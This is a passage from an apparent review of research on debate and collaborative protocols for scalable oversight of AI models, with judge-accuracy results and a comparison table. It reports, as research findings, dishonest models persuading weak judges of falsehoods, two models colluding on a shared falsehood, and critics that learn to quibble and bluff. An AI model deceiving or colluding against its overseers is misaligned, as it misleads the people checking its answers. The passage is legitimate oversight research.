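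Rebuttals again added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The benefit also didn't come just from hearing two models instead of one. When two solvers worked independently and each defended its own solution, the judge's verdicts were no better than with one solver in one pairing and significantly worse in another. This setup was called double consultancy, but the two solvers could both defend the same answer, so the judge didn't necessarily hear a case for each side.

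The critic in these experiments was free to agree with the solver, and its training didn't reward it for winning. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdicts became about as good as the critic's own, to within three points. This suggests that the judge benefited more from a good second opinion than from a contest. This setup also provides little evidence about critics that try to win, which Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 learned to quibble and bluff.

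### Advisers who try to agree

If debate's benefits come mostly from a second informed opinion, the two models might do better by working together. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a protocol they call disagreement resolution, which borrows from human mediation. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. It then either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and then the judge reads the exchange and answers.

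Judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, compared with 49.2% with debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and in 11 of 12 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model in a pair started out right about half the time. However, a judge who ignored the discussion and always sided with the more accurate model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. In practice, a judge may not know which model that is.

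The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap."

They prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and both advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. A very weak judge can only guess between two debaters and so is right about half the time. If the advisers come to agree, the judge can adopt their answer. Both advisers end up with the correct answer at least 1 − 8β of the time, where β is the Brier score (the average squared error in stated confidence) of the worse adviser. If β is 0.02, they do so at least 84% of the time.

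The guarantee beats a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625. The experiment could not have shown this, because Jiang and colleagues recorded confidence as low, medium or high and converted these to 25%, 50% and 75%. Even an adviser that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of exactly 0.0625. The measured values were around 0.1 when the models kept or adopted correct answers and around 0.5 when they kept or adopted wrong ones. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experimental result, though the result may well hold up.

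Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which leaves out most of the problem when the danger is persuasion. They say debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. A model trying to make the judge believe something false gains nothing by looking for the real crux or giving up its answer. It can hold out until the other model concedes, and the judge will probably accept the result as a consensus. A more persuasive model might be better at getting that concession.

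Two dishonest models could also agree on the same falsehood, which is the risk Irving and colleagues saw in rewarding debaters jointly. Debate's opposed rewards don't always prevent this, but disagreement resolution has no opposed rewards at all.

A small test of persuasiveness showed no harm to judge accuracy. Jiang and colleagues applied best-of-2 and best-of-4 selection to one model at a time on 126 graduate-level science questions. The judge got 85 right without selection and between 84 and 90 with it, depending on the model and the number of drafts. But selecting among four drafts from a model that is trying to cooperate is very different from training a model to win.

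Collaboration also lost its advantage with stronger judges. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set but trailed by about three points for stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues think a strong judge can learn something from the disagreement itself.

### When the debaters are far ahead of the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between debaters and judge widens. They had models of many strengths debate and judge, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Picking the correct answer counted as a win for the judge over the debaters. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers.

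On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no harder to judge when they debated. The results were similar for QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role. Improving the debaters therefore barely changed judge accuracy in this experiment. This result is more modest than that of the tournament by Khan and colleagues, but it would still count in debate's favour as a safeguard against persuasive models.

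Engels and colleagues then estimated how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones, sometimes through a chain. In a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. For debate, they predicted a success rate of 51.7% when the final model was 400 Elo points above the first judge, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

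Debate had the highest predicted success rate of the four forms of oversight tested, at 51.7%, while the other three had rates between 9% and 14%. But a judge who tosses a coin succeeds in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the others, which included finding hidden flaws in computer code. A rate of 51.7% would therefore mean that the debates gave the judge almost no useful information. The predicted success rates generally fell further as the gap grew, with debate's levelling off near 50%. These predictions extend lines fitted to the experimental results and assume that the debaters really oppose each other.

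Together with the critic experiments, this suggests that debate helps most when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, because a judge nearly as capable as the debaters doesn't need much help and one far behind can't use it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with model judges. Debate may work across a wider gap when the judge can check a hidden text through verified quotations, since matching a quotation to an answer takes much less ability than following an expert argument.

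### Format and model strength together

The question of whether to add an opponent or use a less persuasive model calls for comparisons that vary both. The table below sorts the main studies in this way. It counts models up to the original GPT-4 as weaker and GPT-4-Turbo and later large models as stronger, and gives judge accuracy in each case:

| Format and type of judge | Weaker models | Stronger models |
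| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy, people | Michael and colleagues: GPT-4, 80% | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo, 78%; Rahman and colleagues: GPT-4o, 60%; Carro and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, 49%; Jones and colleagues: GPT-4.5, 47% |
| Consultancy, models | Arnesen and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, 68% | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo, 54% |
| Both sides without rebuttal, people | Si and colleagues: GPT-3.5, about 69% | No data on accuracy |
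| Both sides without rebuttal, models | Arnesen and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, 75% | Jiang and colleagues: two pairs of models, 57% |
| Debate, people | Michael and colleagues: GPT-4, 78% | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo, 88%; Rahman and colleagues: GPT-4o, 70%; Carro and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, 58% |
| Debate, models | Arnesen and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, 77% | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo, 76%; Jiang and colleagues: two pairs of models, 49% |

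Comparing the two columns directly would be a mistake, because differences in questions and judges probably matter more than differences in models. Only Khan and colleagues tested weaker and stronger models with human judges in both formats within one study, but their weaker models also had less knowledge and were worse at quoting.

The comparisons don't include people who read a strong model's case for each side without any rebuttal. Recent studies of balanced chatbots measured trust and attitudes instead of accuracy. The gap is unfortunate because this format, double consultancy, gave model judges most of debate's benefit and would be cheaper and simpler to build into a product. Nobody knows whether people would do as well with it, or whether false balance would mislead more of them.

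The weaker models in the table, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, were less persuasive than later models partly because they understood the material less well. A developer who wanted a less persuasive assistant today would start with a knowledgeable model and make it argue less effectively, and none of the studies in the weaker-model column tested such a model.
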